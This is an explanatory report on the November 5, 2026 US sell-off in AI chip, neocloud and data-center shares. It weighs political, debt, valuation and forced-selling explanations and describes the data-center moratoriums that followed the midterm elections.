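# The AI stock sell-off of November 5, 2026: causes, spread and consequences

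## What happened on November 5, 2026

On Thursday, November 5, 2026, US share prices had their worst day in nineteen months. The Nasdaq Composite, which covers nearly all shares on the technology-heavy Nasdaq exchange, fell 5.5%. The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies and the usual measure of the whole market, fell 4.4%. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an older index of 30 big companies, fell 3.4%. The biggest losers were companies that make chips for artificial intelligence (AI), rent out their use, or equip the data centers that house them. Two days earlier, Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, and voters in several states had backed limits on new data centers. Most news reports that evening linked the sell-off to these results, but AI shares had already been falling since October 6. The sell-off started a worldwide argument over whether an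 AI bubble, a rise in prices well beyond what expected earnings could justify, was bursting.

### The companies and the indexes

AI models run on specialized chips, above all Nvidia's, in data centers that use as much electricity as a town. Two kinds of company buy most of the chips. Hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, are very large technology companies that build and run their own data centers. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are smaller companies that buy chips, largely with borrowed money, and rent out access to them, often to hyperscalers. Spending on lasting assets such as chips and data centers is called capital expenditure, or capex. This spending is revenue for the companies' suppliers, so doubts about construction affect many shares at once. Associated Press' *Brutal AI stock sell-off sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) reports that the build-out drives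 much of US economic growth, and that fewer new data centers would mean fewer chip purchases and less demand for electricity and equipment.

A stock index is a weighted average of share prices. The Nasdaq Composite and the S&P 500 weight each company by its market value, which is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. AI chipmakers have grown so large that a 1% move in Nvidia shifts the S&P 500 more than a 1% move in nearly any other stock. The Dow weights companies by share price instead, and the largest AI companies count for less in it.

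### The closing figures

According to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI selloff sparks market rout* (2026), the Nasdaq Composite fell 1,421.52 points to 24,315, the S&P 500 fell 334.89 to 7,353.73, and the Dow fell 1,833.06 to 51,523.06. All three had their worst day since April 2025, when President Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs shook markets worldwide. The VIX, an index of the price swings that traders expect, jumped 70% to 28.18, its highest close since late March.

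The Nasdaq Composite was now 11.9% below its record close of October 6. Traders call a fall of at least 10% from a recent peak a correction, and a fall of 20% a bear market. The S&P 500 was 5.9% below its own October 6 close, while the Dow was less than two points from its level that day. The Dow had still been about 5% below its August peak on October 6, according to The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings* (2026).

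The losses started with AI chip shares, which fell early on Thursday while most stocks rose. By late morning, the Nasdaq Composite was down 5% and the Dow only 2.1%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI wipeout erases post-election rally* (2026). Nearly all of the Nasdaq's loss for the day had occurred by then, but more than a third of the Dow's came afterwards. At some point before 3:41 p.m., four of the S&P 500's 11 sectors were still up on the day, with makers of household staples up 1.5%, but all 11 were down at the close.

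### What the headline numbers refer to

The most repeated figure, a loss of $2.5 trillion, comes from a Reuters report that The Straits Times ran as *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). It refers to the Nasdaq 100, an index of the 100 largest non-financial companies on the exchange. That index fell 6.4%, which implies that its companies were worth about $39 trillion on Wednesday evening ($2.5 trillion divided by 0.064). The broader Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%. The two indexes are easy to confuse because people call both "the Nasdaq".

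*Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026) put the loss for US stocks as a whole at roughly $3 trillion. *Fortune* published that article nineteen minutes before trading ended, and the market fell further after its early-afternoon readings, so the final figure was probably higher. *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* (Mollman, 2026) gave a loss of about $1 trillion for the "Magnificent Seven", the big technology companies that include Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft. These totals overlap, so they can't be added together: the seven all belong to the Nasdaq 100, and nearly all of the Nasdaq 100 belongs to the US market. Subtracting the seven's loss from the Nasdaq 100's leaves about $1.5 trillion for the index's other, smaller members.

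The timing of reports also explains why some accounts have the S&P 500 down "about 4%" when it closed down 4.4%. CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* (2026) had it down 3.9% in the early afternoon. Gioino wrote "nearly 4%" and gave the day's low as 7,394.49, which is 41 points above the close.

These trillions were market value, not cash. Market value is the latest share price multiplied by the number of shares in existence, and that price is set by the minority of shares that change hands on a given day. The fall on November 5 didn't shrink any company's bank balance. But a fall like this makes it more expensive for a company to raise new money by selling shares, makes lenders less willing to lend to it, and makes its shareholders feel less rich.

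### From the record to the rebound

On the day of the record, UBS's global head of equities, Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi, was already warning that the rally had narrowed to fewer companies (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum*, 2026). Ten days later, both the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite finished their worst week in months (ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 10/16/2026*, 2026, gives the daily changes). On October 22, another drop in AI shares pulled down markets around the world and gave the S&P 500 its worst day since July (ABC News, *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026*, 2026). The Nasdaq Composite lost 5.2% in October (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks close mixed as tech sell-off offsets industrial gains*, 2026). By Reuters' count, November 5 was the index's fifth fall of more than 500 points since the middle of October.

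| Date | Event | Nasdaq Composite | S&P 500 | Dow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 6 | Record closes for the Nasdaq Composite and S&P 500 | 27,600 (+0.5%) | 7,819 (+0.6%) | 51,521 (+0.5%) |
| October 16 | Mid-October slide: worst week in months | −2.1% on the day | −1.1% on the day | |
| Late October | Big technology companies report earnings; levels are for October 30 | 25,437 | 7,580 | 51,770 |
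| November 3 | Midterm elections | 25,372 (+0.8%) | 7,569 (+0.4%) | 51,787 (−0.4%) |
| November 4 | Post-election rally, though AI chip shares fall | 25,737 (+1.4%) | 7,689 (+1.6%) | 53,356 (+3.0%) |
| November 5 | The sell-off | 24,315 (−5.5%) | 7,354 (−4.4%) | 51,523 (−3.4%) |
| November 6 | Partial rebound | 24,579 (+1.1%) | +0.3% | −0.5% |

On the evening of the vote, before anyone knew the results, the Nasdaq Composite was already 8.1% below its record. That was about two thirds of how far it had fallen by November 5.

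The rally of November 4 makes the next day look worse than it was. The Dow had its best day after a midterm election in 44 years, helped by a fall of more than 8% in the price of oil. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge following midterm elections, oil plunge* (2026) shows that the indexes rose while AI chip shares fell because Microsoft, Amazon and Apple each gained more than 5%, which outweighed the chipmakers' losses. From election day to Thursday's close, the Nasdaq Composite lost 4.2%, the S&P 500 2.8% and the Dow 0.5%. A good part of Thursday's loss in the S&P 500 and the Dow therefore reversed Wednesday's gain.

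Stocks recovered slightly on Friday after a strong jobs report, and *What's really behind Wall Street's post-election whiplash* (Barrett, 2026) connected the two. The Nasdaq Composite regained 264 points, less than a fifth of what it had lost the day before, and Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Adds 264 Points as Tech Stocks Rebound* noted that it still ended the week lower. It was down 3.4% from the previous Friday.

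### The competing explanations

Reporters and analysts offered several causes that day, often in the same sentence. Reuters wrote that the Democratic victory could stall construction and force a reckoning for smaller firms that higher interest rates had already left short of funding. Politics, debt and interest rates could all have contributed, since an election might set off a fall that debt then makes much larger. But each cause would produce a different pattern in when the losses occurred and who bore them.

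Most people attributed the sell-off to politics. Trump blamed the election. Michael O'Rourke, a strategist at the brokerage JonesTrading, pointed to the governorships that Democrats had won, since governors can slow new data centers. If this explanation is right, the losses should begin as the results come in and be largest for companies that depend on sites still awaiting permits. Owners of finished data centers should do better, because a moratorium (a temporary legal halt to approvals) would make capacity scarcer. Prices should also recover if the new officials turn out to be milder than their campaigns suggested. AI chip shares did drop on November 4, which fits this explanation. The much bigger fall a day later is harder to explain, and so is the slide in October, unless investors had expected a Democratic sweep. But Xinhua's *U.S. stocks trade mixed as chips rebound* (2026) reported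 that chip shares rose on election day, which would be strange if investors had expected a sweep.

Under the debt explanation, the sell-off began with lenders. Neoclouds must keep borrowing to buy chips, so lenders who doubt them can stop their growth even if no governor acts. If this explanation is right, strain should have appeared in the bond market before the stock market, and the most indebted companies should have fallen first and furthest, wherever their data centers are. Companies that can pay for construction out of their own earnings should have held up better. The timing gives this explanation some support. Reuters traced the financing worries about neoclouds back to late summer, and CoreWeave and Nebius had each lost at least half their market value since October 6.

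A different worry is that AI spending will not earn enough to justify itself, however easy it is to finance. Ted Parkhill of Incline Investment Management described the market as moving "from the promise of AI to the price of AI". If this worry is driving the sell-off, share prices should fall mostly around quarterly results, when companies disclose what they spend and what they earn from it, and a state government changing its mind would not bring prices back. This view could also fit the rise in hyperscalers' shares on November 4. Hyperscalers should suffer because they are the ones spending the money, but if the spending is wasteful, anything that forces them to slow down saves them cash.

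Interest rates look more like a source of the neoclouds' debt problem than a cause of the sell-off on November 5. Higher rates make borrowing for construction more expensive and reduce the present value of profits expected many years from now. If rates had caused the sell-off, government bond yields should have risen that day or just before it, and shares that depend on distant profits should have fallen whether or not they had anything to do with AI. But yields had fallen after the election and were steady on Thursday morning, according to Associated Press' *AI stocks keep falling, as oil prices and bond yields steady* (2026). High yields also hadn't prevented the October 6 record, when the ten-year Treasury yield was about 5.28%, close to its highest in decades.

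Finally, some of the selling may have had little to do with anyone's opinion of AI. Investors who buy shares with borrowed money must put up more cash when prices fall, or sell if they can't. Some funds also cut their holdings automatically when volatility rises. Forced selling should cause a fall out of proportion to the news, hit the most popular holdings hardest, and spread to unrelated companies as investors sell whatever they can. Prices should then rebound quickly once the forced selling ends. Jay Hatfield, chief executive of Infrastructure Capital Advisors, called the day "a true panic", and the way the losses spread through the afternoon fits this pattern. The rebound is more ambiguous. Based on the close reported in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks rebound as CoreWeave reignites AI rally* (2026), the S&P 500 had recovered about four fifths of its loss by November 11. But Xinhua's *U.S. stocks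 plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026) reported that a new plunge on November 20 took it and the Dow into correction. Separating forced selling from ordinary fear would take more than index closes; it would require figures on margin loans (the loans investors use to buy shares) and on what the funds sold.

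## Which shares fell, and in what order

On Wednesday, November 4, the worst losses were among companies that build, power or rent out data centers. Most chipmakers fell only a little, and the hyperscalers rose. On Thursday the chipmakers fell sharply, and the hyperscalers fell too, though by less than the market. Wednesday's closing figures below come from The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends higher after Democrats win Congress; data centre stocks tumble* (2026) and Kiplinger's *Dow Rallies 1,569 Points on Midterm Relief*. Thursday's come from AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026), Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Plunges 1,421 Points in Tech Rout* and The Straits Times' evening report.

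| Type of company | Share or index | November 4 | November 5 | Both days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | Microsoft | +6.7% | −3.6% | +2.9% |
| | Amazon | +6.1% | −2.2% | +3.8% |
| | Alphabet | +3.2% | −2.2% | +0.9% |
| | Meta | +1.4% | −4.0% | −2.7% |
| Chipmakers | Philadelphia index of chip shares | −3.1% | −12% | −15% |
| | Nvidia | −3.2% | −9.3% | −12.2% |
| | AMD | +1.0% | −17.3% | −16.5% |
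| | Micron | | −17.5% | |
| | Sandisk | | −22.3% | |
| | Qualcomm | | −9.5% | |
| Neoclouds | CoreWeave | −9.9% | −9.8% | −18.7% |
| | Nebius | | −15% | |
| Data-center operators | IREN | −11% | −14% or worse | −23% or worse |
| | Applied Digital | −6.7% | −14% or worse | −20% or worse |
| | Core Scientific | −10% | | |
| | Hut 8 | −23% | | |
| Power and equipment | GE Vernova | | −7.5% | |
| | Constellation Energy | | −2.5% | |
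| | Caterpillar | −5.2% | | |
| Whole market | S&P 500 | +1.6% | −4.4% | −2.8% |

Gioino also reports that on Wednesday Vistra, a power producer, fell 14% and Vertiv, which makes cooling and electrical equipment for data centers, fell 13%. Gioino does not say whether these were closing figures.

Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet were worth more on Thursday evening than on election day, while Nvidia, AMD, CoreWeave, IREN and Applied Digital all lost at least 12% over the same two days. Investors who expected slower construction would make these trades, because a delay costs the suppliers revenue but saves their customers money. The Straits Times gave roughly that account on Wednesday, saying that a slowdown would ease the demands on the big companies' cash and strain the finances of the smaller ones. But investors who thought the big companies were overspending would have made the same trades,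 so the split fits both the political explanation and doubts about the return on AI spending.

AppLovin, which runs an AI-powered advertising platform, rose 31% on Thursday after its quarterly earnings beat analysts' estimates. Although it is only one company, its rise is some evidence against a general loss of faith in AI, because investors were still willing to pay more for a business that makes money from AI without depending on new data centers.

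Hut 8, IREN and Core Scientific lost between 10% and 23% on Wednesday alone, even though moratoriums should have helped owners of finished data centers. This is a weak test, though, because much of these companies' market value depends on sites they plan to build. The results for power producers were also mixed. Constellation, which owns nuclear plants that are already running, fell less than the market on Thursday, but Vistra, which also owns running plants, fell far more on Wednesday. This may be partly because Vistra does much of its business in Texas, where the incoming governor had campaigned for a pause on data-center approvals.

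The debt explanation fits Wednesday's losses well but Thursday's poorly. CoreWeave, which depends on borrowing, lost three times as much as Nvidia on Wednesday. On Thursday the two lost almost the same, although Nvidia is very profitable and has no trouble paying its bills. AMD, Micron and Sandisk lost much more than CoreWeave.

The share price of Micron, which makes memory chips, had tripled during the year, and that of Sandisk, another memory-chip maker, had quadrupled. Kiplinger described Thursday's selling as investors taking profits on some of the year's biggest gainers. It quoted David Bahnsen, an investment manager, who blamed valuations "completely disconnected from reality". This year's gains can't explain why Nvidia had its worst day since January 2025. According to AP, the fall left Nvidia down 2.6% for 2026, so it had been up only about 7% the evening before. Long-term holders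 still had large profits to take, though, because the shares had risen 39%, 171% and 239% in the three previous years.

### Separating a share's own fall from the market's

When the S&P 500 falls 4.4%, most shares fall with it, and some always move more than others. To find the part of a fall that belongs to the share itself, economists use an event study. They first take a stretch of ordinary trading before the event, often about a year, and fit a line relating the share's daily returns to the market's. The line has two numbers. Alpha is the share's average return on a day when the market doesn't move. Beta is the percentage by which the share typically moves when the market moves 1%. Then, for the day of the event:

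abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × market return)

Suppose a chip share has a beta of 1.5 and an alpha of zero (daily alphas are usually tiny). If the market falls 4.4%, the share should fall 1.5 × 4.4 = 6.6%. If it falls 17%, about as much as AMD did, its abnormal fall is 17 − 6.6 = 10.4 percentage points. The last step is to compare this with the share's usual abnormal returns. An abnormal fall of ten points would be extraordinary for most large companies, but somewhat less so for a chip share after October 2026, when large daily swings had become common.

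Under the same assumed beta, Nvidia and CoreWeave both had larger abnormal falls on Wednesday than on Thursday, when the rest of the market also fell. The market rose 1.6% on Wednesday, which predicts a 2.4% rise for Nvidia. Nvidia fell 3.2% instead, an abnormal fall of 5.6 points, compared with 2.7 points on Thursday. CoreWeave's abnormal fall was 12.3 points on Wednesday and 3.2 points on Thursday.

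The formula understates the abnormal falls of AI shares, because these shares make up much of the "market" it compares them with. On Thursday morning most US stocks rose, according to AP, yet the S&P 500 was down more than 3%. AI shares caused most of the index's fall, but the formula uses that fall to predict each AI share's loss and subtracts the prediction from the actual loss. If AI shares make up 40% of the index and fall 8%, while all other shares fall 2%, the index falls 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4%, the same as on November 5. Measured against the other shares alone, the chip share's predicted fall is 1.5 × 2 = 3%, and its abnormal fall is 14 points instead of 10.4. The estimated beta is also too high as a measure of an AI share's link to the rest of the economy, because the share tends to move with an index full of AI shares.

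A proper study would use a benchmark without AI shares. With the imagined 2% fall, Nvidia's abnormal loss on Thursday is 6.3 points, slightly more than Wednesday's 5.6. CoreWeave's is 6.8, far below Wednesday's 12.3. Any benchmark that rose on Wednesday and fell on Thursday would make Wednesday the worse day for CoreWeave, because its raw losses on the two days were nearly equal.

Adjusting for a benchmark does not remove the effect of other news about the same company. On Thursday Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some data-center projects from Nebius, IREN and Nscale. Part of the fall in Nebius and IREN shares may be a response to that report, but an event study dated to the election would attribute that part to the vote.

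### Why the chipmakers fell a day late

Gioino wrote that the drop came a day late. That was true of the rout in chip shares and the fall in the wider market, but neoclouds and data-center operators had already fallen a day earlier. EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026) points out that no new restriction took effect on Thursday and that the coverage described policies that might come.

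Investors may have needed an extra day to work out what the governors' races meant, since Wednesday's rally was about control of Congress and the hope of an end to the Iran war. *Nasdaq enters correction as AI stocks sink after midterm elections* (Almazora, 2026) quotes Melissa Brown of SimCorp, an investment software company, who said on Thursday that investors "appear to be recognizing" that some of the winners want to slow construction. It also quotes Tim Holland of the investment firm Orion, who described investors as "stepping away" until they understood the effect on AI spending.

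But by Wednesday Keith Parker, a strategist at the bank UBS, had already written that the biggest effect on shares would probably come from state regulation of data centers, and Scott Chronert of Citi had warned that a slower buildout would change the outlook for many suppliers. Traders also reacted to the election in other shares that day. Trump Media, the president's social media company, fell 24.5%, a fund of solar shares gained almost 6%, and the big defense contractors fell. Nvidia is among the most closely watched companies in the world, so it would be odd if investors had needed longer to judge the election's effect on it than on solar companies.

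Asian markets fell overnight, with South Korea's Kospi index losing 5.3%. They were largely reacting to Wednesday's losses in US data-center shares, so they can't be the original cause of Thursday's losses, but they may have helped spread the selling from data-center companies to memory-chip makers. The Korean market depends heavily on two such chip makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, and their American counterparts, Micron and Sandisk, were among the worst performers in New York a few hours later.

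Two chip companies had also disappointed investors. Qualcomm, which sells mainly phone chips, reported results on Wednesday after trading closed. Its profit and revenue beat expectations, but the midpoint of its earnings forecast was $2.25 a share, less than 1% below the $2.27 that analysts had expected. Arm, which designs chips, was down 11% during Thursday's session, and Gioino attributed both companies' falls to weaker earnings. A small miss in phone chips seems unlikely to explain a 9% fall in Nvidia. The timing also weakens this explanation, because Qualcomm recovered some ground while chip shares in general were on their way to a 12% loss. It was down 13% at about 11:15 a.m., according to Conlon, Leask and colleagues (2026), in *Nasdaq plummets into correction territory, Dow slides more than 1,000 points*, but closed down 9.5%.

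AMD's fall is the hardest to explain by company news. The company had forecast faster growth for 2027 than analysts expected, and its data-center sales were surging. Its shares rose 1% on Wednesday, when most chip shares fell, and then lost 17.3%.

### How far forced selling can explain it

Forced selling could explain the delay without any new information. An investor who had borrowed to hold CoreWeave and Hut 8 would have lost heavily on Wednesday and needed cash. The quickest way to raise it would have been to sell shares in a large, easily traded company such as Nvidia or AMD. Such sales would have made the second group of shares fall a day after the first, even when a company had reported good results, as AMD had. This explanation is plausible, but it remains a conjecture without records of who sold.

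Leveraged funds are easier to check, because their selling follows a formula. Such a fund promises its investors a multiple, often two or three times, of an index's return each day. Take a two-times chip fund with $100 million of investors' money and therefore $200 million of exposure to chip shares. If the shares fall 12%, the exposure shrinks to $176 million and the investors' money to $76 million. The fund now needs exposure of only 2 × 76 = $152 million, so it must sell $24 million. In general the amount is

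sale = fund's assets × L × (L − 1) × fall in the index

where L is the multiple. A three-times fund of the same size would have to sell $72 million. The funds do most of this near the close, when they know the day's return, so their selling should show up as a late fall in chip shares.

Some selling came late in the day. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported AMD down 15% at about 2:11 p.m., and the stock closed down 17.3%. The chip index had been down as much as 11.2% by then and closed down 12%. Microsoft's loss grew from 2% to 3.6%. But Nvidia hardly moved in those last two hours, and CoreWeave's loss narrowed from 12% to 9.8%. Leveraged chip funds alone would not have produced that pattern.

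Most of the fall in technology shares came well before the selling at the end of the day. Eastmoney's *美股恐慌指数VIX飙升逾62% 突破27点关口* (2026), a Chinese market bulletin issued at 10:53 a.m. New York time, reported the Nasdaq Composite down 5.35%. The index then regained about a percentage point before sliding again. Late selling can explain why the Nasdaq closed near its low, but not why it fell more than 5% in the first hour and a half of trading.

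Options may have added to the selling. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share falls. Tiarsmith (2026), in *Wall Street's Fear Gauge Jumped More Than 11 Points In A Day*, reported that puts accounted for $1.5 billion of the $1.7 billion traders had paid for options on a large chip-share fund. Dealers who sell puts usually protect themselves by selling the underlying shares, and they sell more as prices drop. That would deepen a fall, but the totals don't show how much of this selling dealers did on Thursday.

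The spread of losses to other industries is better evidence that investors were rushing to raise cash. Conlon and colleagues found that household staples, energy and utilities were all up in the late morning. Almazora reported that by the afternoon every sector was down, and falling shares on the Nasdaq outnumbered rising ones by more than five to one. Gioino reported four rising sectors, evidently before the losses had spread that far.

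For part of the morning, investors were moving money out of AI shares and into safer ones, such as Chevron and Johnson & Johnson. That looks like a decision about AI in particular, and AI shares suffered the larger part of their losses that morning. In the afternoon, investors sold the safer industries as well. Fear of a moratorium on data centers doesn't explain why they would sell toothpaste makers, so the later selling looks more like general alarm or a need for cash.

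### The VIX

The VIX, often called Wall Street's fear gauge, measures how much traders expect the S&P 500 to move, in either direction, over the next 30 days. The exchange operator Cboe calculates it from the prices of options on the index, so it rises when traders pay more for protection. The VIX is an annualized percentage, and dividing it by the square root of 252, roughly the number of trading days in a year, gives a typical daily move.

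On Wednesday the VIX closed at 16.61, which implies daily moves of about 1%. This was below its average for the past year of 18.1 (Tiarsmith, 2026, *Wall Street's Fear Gauge Went From 16.61 to 28.18*). Options traders had already had a full day to react to the election results and the fall in neoclouds, and they still expected a calm month. On Thursday the S&P 500 fell by more than four times the daily move they had priced in.

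Thursday's 70% jump to 28.18 was a rise of 11.57 points. Reports described it as the largest rise since December 2024, the largest since April 2025 and the third largest since 1990. All three can be right, because some count in percent and others in points:

- **In percent**, the last bigger jump was in December 2024, when the VIX rose 74% in a day. 24/7 Wall St.'s *VIX Spiked 70% on November 5* (2026) puts only two days since 1990 ahead of November 5, which makes it the third largest and not a record.
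- **In points**, the last bigger jump was in April 2025, during the tariff crisis. The VIX then rose about 15 points in a day, but from a starting level of 30, so the rise was only about 51%.

Figures of around 62% also circulated. Eastmoney's morning bulletin had one, with the VIX at 27.03, and they fall short of the closing change.

The percentage rise makes the day look more extreme than the level does, because the VIX started so low. A reading of 28.18 is high, but the index had closed at 31.05 on March 27, 2026. Adam Turnquist, a strategist at the brokerage LPL Financial, said before the market closed that volatility had not reached the extremes that have historically marked capitulation, the point at which frightened holders give up and sell. The VIX was back at 17.49 by November 11, but it closed at 25.46 on November 17, reversing about three-quarters of that decline.

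## What the elections changed for data centers

The vote on November 3 changed very little law immediately. Democrats won both houses of Congress, but the new members take their seats in January. According to *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity* (Stock and Thornton, 2026), candidates who had promised to stop or pause data-center construction statewide won the governorships of Ohio, Georgia, Michigan, New Mexico and Texas. They also take office in January. The winners in New York and Oregon had pledged to extend existing pauses, and candidates who wanted moratoriums were leading in Alaska and Kansas. The only new limits voters enacted directly were local.

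Opposition to data centers crosses party lines, so a Republican recovery would not necessarily reverse these results. In a Pew survey of 10,548 adults in July and August, 60% said they would be uncomfortable with a new data center in their area. Gibbs (2026), in *Map shows states welcoming data centers, and those pushing back*, reports that the figure was 68% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. State legislators began responding well before November. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, found that only about 11% of data-center bills in the 2026 legislatures offered new or larger incentives, compared with 32% in a set reviewed a year earlier.

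*Newsweek* also found that members of Congress who supported data centers were more likely to lose their seats than members who opposed them. But Mollman notes that Republicans in Congress were friendlier to data centers than Democrats. Because Republicans lost both houses, supporters of data centers would probably have lost more often even if no voter had cared about the issue.

### What the ballot measures do

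Voters chose restrictions or bans in all but one of 41 local measures, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). *Voters will decide on 41 data center ballot measures amid rising backlash* (Merino, 2026) also counted 41, in eight states. Bloomberg Economics counted 46 that had passed or were on track to pass, including at least 17 outright bans on large data centers.

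Ohio had 21 of the 41, spread over 18 municipalities. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*, describes five kinds:

| Kind of measure | Number | Where | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or tight limit, often on data centers using more than 25 megawatts | 13 | Conneaut, Defiance, Granville, Grove City, Hubbard, Monroeville, Oregon, Pataskala, Piqua, Sunbury, Trenton, Upper Sandusky, Urbana | Keeps large projects out of the town |
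| Referendum on rezoning | 4 | Wilmington | Four sites stay rural residential instead of becoming industrial |
| Zoning restriction to preserve farmland | 2 | Monroe and Sprigg townships | Limits where large data centers can go |
| Block on a single campus | 1 | Ashville | Would stop a campus already under construction |
| Conditions on tax breaks | 1 | Perry | Developers must limit noise and make financial commitments to the village first |

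Some of the bans, including those in Sunbury and Pataskala, are amendments to a city's charter, which is the local equivalent of a constitution. Ohio towns already had more than 125 moratoriums, but a moratorium is temporary, and the council that passed it can usually lift it. Changing a charter takes another public vote, so these bans should last longer than the moratoriums.

The votes mostly don't affect data centers already under construction. Trenton's ban passed by 80% to 20%, and its organizers hope it will keep out an 18-building Amazon campus, but it probably won't affect a four-building Amazon campus already going up nearby. Ashville's vote is the exception, but American courts often protect developers who have started building under valid permits, so a court may decide how much effect it has.

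Many of the measures outside Ohio are weaker. The seven in Illinois included nonbinding advisory questions, and the one in New Jersey was also advisory. A Wisconsin measure requires voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million. One community in California and one in Florida banned data centers, and one in Nevada refused to allow them in one area. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

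Local bans have held up little capacity so far, presumably because a developer whom one town turns away can try the next. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the capacity held up at 2.3 gigawatts, about 6% of the 38 gigawatts due to come online in 2027. (A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.)

A statewide ban would be harder to avoid. Campaigners in Ohio want to put a constitutional amendment against big data centers on the ballot in 2027, but Kasler (2026), in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*, reports that this year's record turnout means they must collect more signatures. Ohio requires signatures equal to 10% of the votes cast in the last race for governor.

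### Who can stop a data center

A developer needs several separate permissions, and losing any one of them can be enough.

Local governments control zoning, which determines whether a piece of land can hold an industrial building. Their power varies a lot between states. Ohio townships can zone, for example, while Texas counties have almost no zoning power, so a project outside city limits in Texas may face no local veto.

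State environmental agencies issue permits for air pollution and water use. Large data centers have backup generators, and some have their own gas turbines, so an agency that issues only air permits can delay a project even if the neighbors welcome it.

Utility commissions and grid operators decide how a data center gets its electricity and who pays for the new lines. This is often the slowest step, even when politics isn't involved. Gibbs (2026), in *Map shows where permitting bill could spur new data centers*, reports that researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that waits for a connection in crowded areas commonly run from four to seven years, and that some utilities quote up to ten.

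Governors work mainly through these agencies. They appoint many of the officials and can press them to stop issuing permits. Governors can also veto bills that grant tax breaks, but they can't rewrite a statute, and developers can sue if an agency refuses permits on grounds the law doesn't allow. In Texas, the three commissioners who run the environmental agency serve six-year terms, so the new governor will start with commissioners her predecessor appointed.

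A Democratic Congress can't impose a nationwide moratorium on data centers over President Trump's objection, because he can veto its bills and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. Trump firmly supports data centers and stays in office until January 2029. The change of control in Congress, which CBS News connected to the sell-off, is therefore the least convincing version of the political explanation. But Congress can refuse to pass a federal law overriding the states' moratoriums. That may have mattered more to investors, because the federal government is now unlikely to override the states' limits for two years or more.

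### The Texas freeze

Texas, the state that worried investors most, had stopped approving data centers before voting began. On August 3 the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, paused all new data-center connections to the main Texas grid until an audit was complete. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports an estimate by the energy research firm BloombergNEF that the order could delay 49.8 gigawatts of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion. In September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency not to issue permits to data-center projects until companies had completed audits of their power and water use. He had called Texas "the epicenter of AI development" less than a year earlier, during a visit by Google's chief executive.

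Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who beat him, promised an "immediate moratorium". Bickerton (2026), in *Texas hits brakes on data centers*, reports that she told a local television station it would cover "any new permits" until the Legislature passed laws to protect residents. Her conditions are long:

- Data-center companies must hire skilled, licensed union labor and stop using non-disclosure agreements.
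- They must prove that households won't pay more for electricity or water, including hidden costs.
- The state ends all subsidies to them.
- A water contract becomes unenforceable if it threatens a community's supply.
- Residents get a say in whether and how data centers come to their area.

The change from Abbott to Hinojosa therefore affects how long the freeze lasts more than whether there is one. Companies could end Abbott's freeze by completing the audits, but only legislators can end Hinojosa's. *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused* (Foxhall, 2026) describes a pause that lasts until the Legislature meets in January and passes protections. The regular session runs for at most 140 days and the next is in 2029, although a governor can call special sessions. If legislators agree on a bill, approvals could resume by the summer. If they don't, and Hinojosa keeps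 her word, the freeze has no obvious end.

It's also unclear what she would freeze. EconoTimes' *Texas Gov.-Elect Hinojosa Seeks Pause on New Data Center Construction* (2026) reported on November 11 that she wanted to suspend construction of new data centers, which sounds broader than a pause on permits. But EconoTimes' *Nomura Sees Greater Permitting Risk for Data Center Projects Planned for 2028* (2026) cites CNBC as reporting that projects under construction would be exempt. The difference matters a great deal to suppliers because those projects are about to take delivery of chips.

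Wells Fargo estimates that 27% of planned US data-center gigawatts are in Texas, according to CNBC. Such figures depend on what counts as planned. Berkeley Lab put proposed capacity in Texas at 30.2 gigawatts in mid-September, slightly behind Pennsylvania's 32.2. BloombergNEF's estimate of delayed demand is much larger than the lab's total for Texas. Developers often apply for power at more sites than they will build on, so some of the demand counted as delayed by a freeze would never have existed.

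Reuters' *Factbox-Companies most exposed to potential US data-center curbs after blue sweep* (2026) says investors were worried that the existing freeze would be extended. This describes the risk more accurately than most headlines did, but it complicates the political explanation of the sell-off, because the Nasdaq Composite set its record on October 6, after Abbott had announced both pauses. Investors must have expected the pauses to be short. A University of Texas poll in August showed Abbott ahead, so Hinojosa's victory could have surprised them. The same poll found that 57% of the state's voters opposed a data center in their community and 30% supported one, which should have made a quick return to the old rules look doubtful whoever won.

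### How much construction is at risk

UBS analysts estimated that pauses could put at risk about 30% of the US data center capacity expected in 2028. The Straits Times reported the figure but not the assumptions behind it, such as which states UBS counted, how long the pauses would last and how likely they were.

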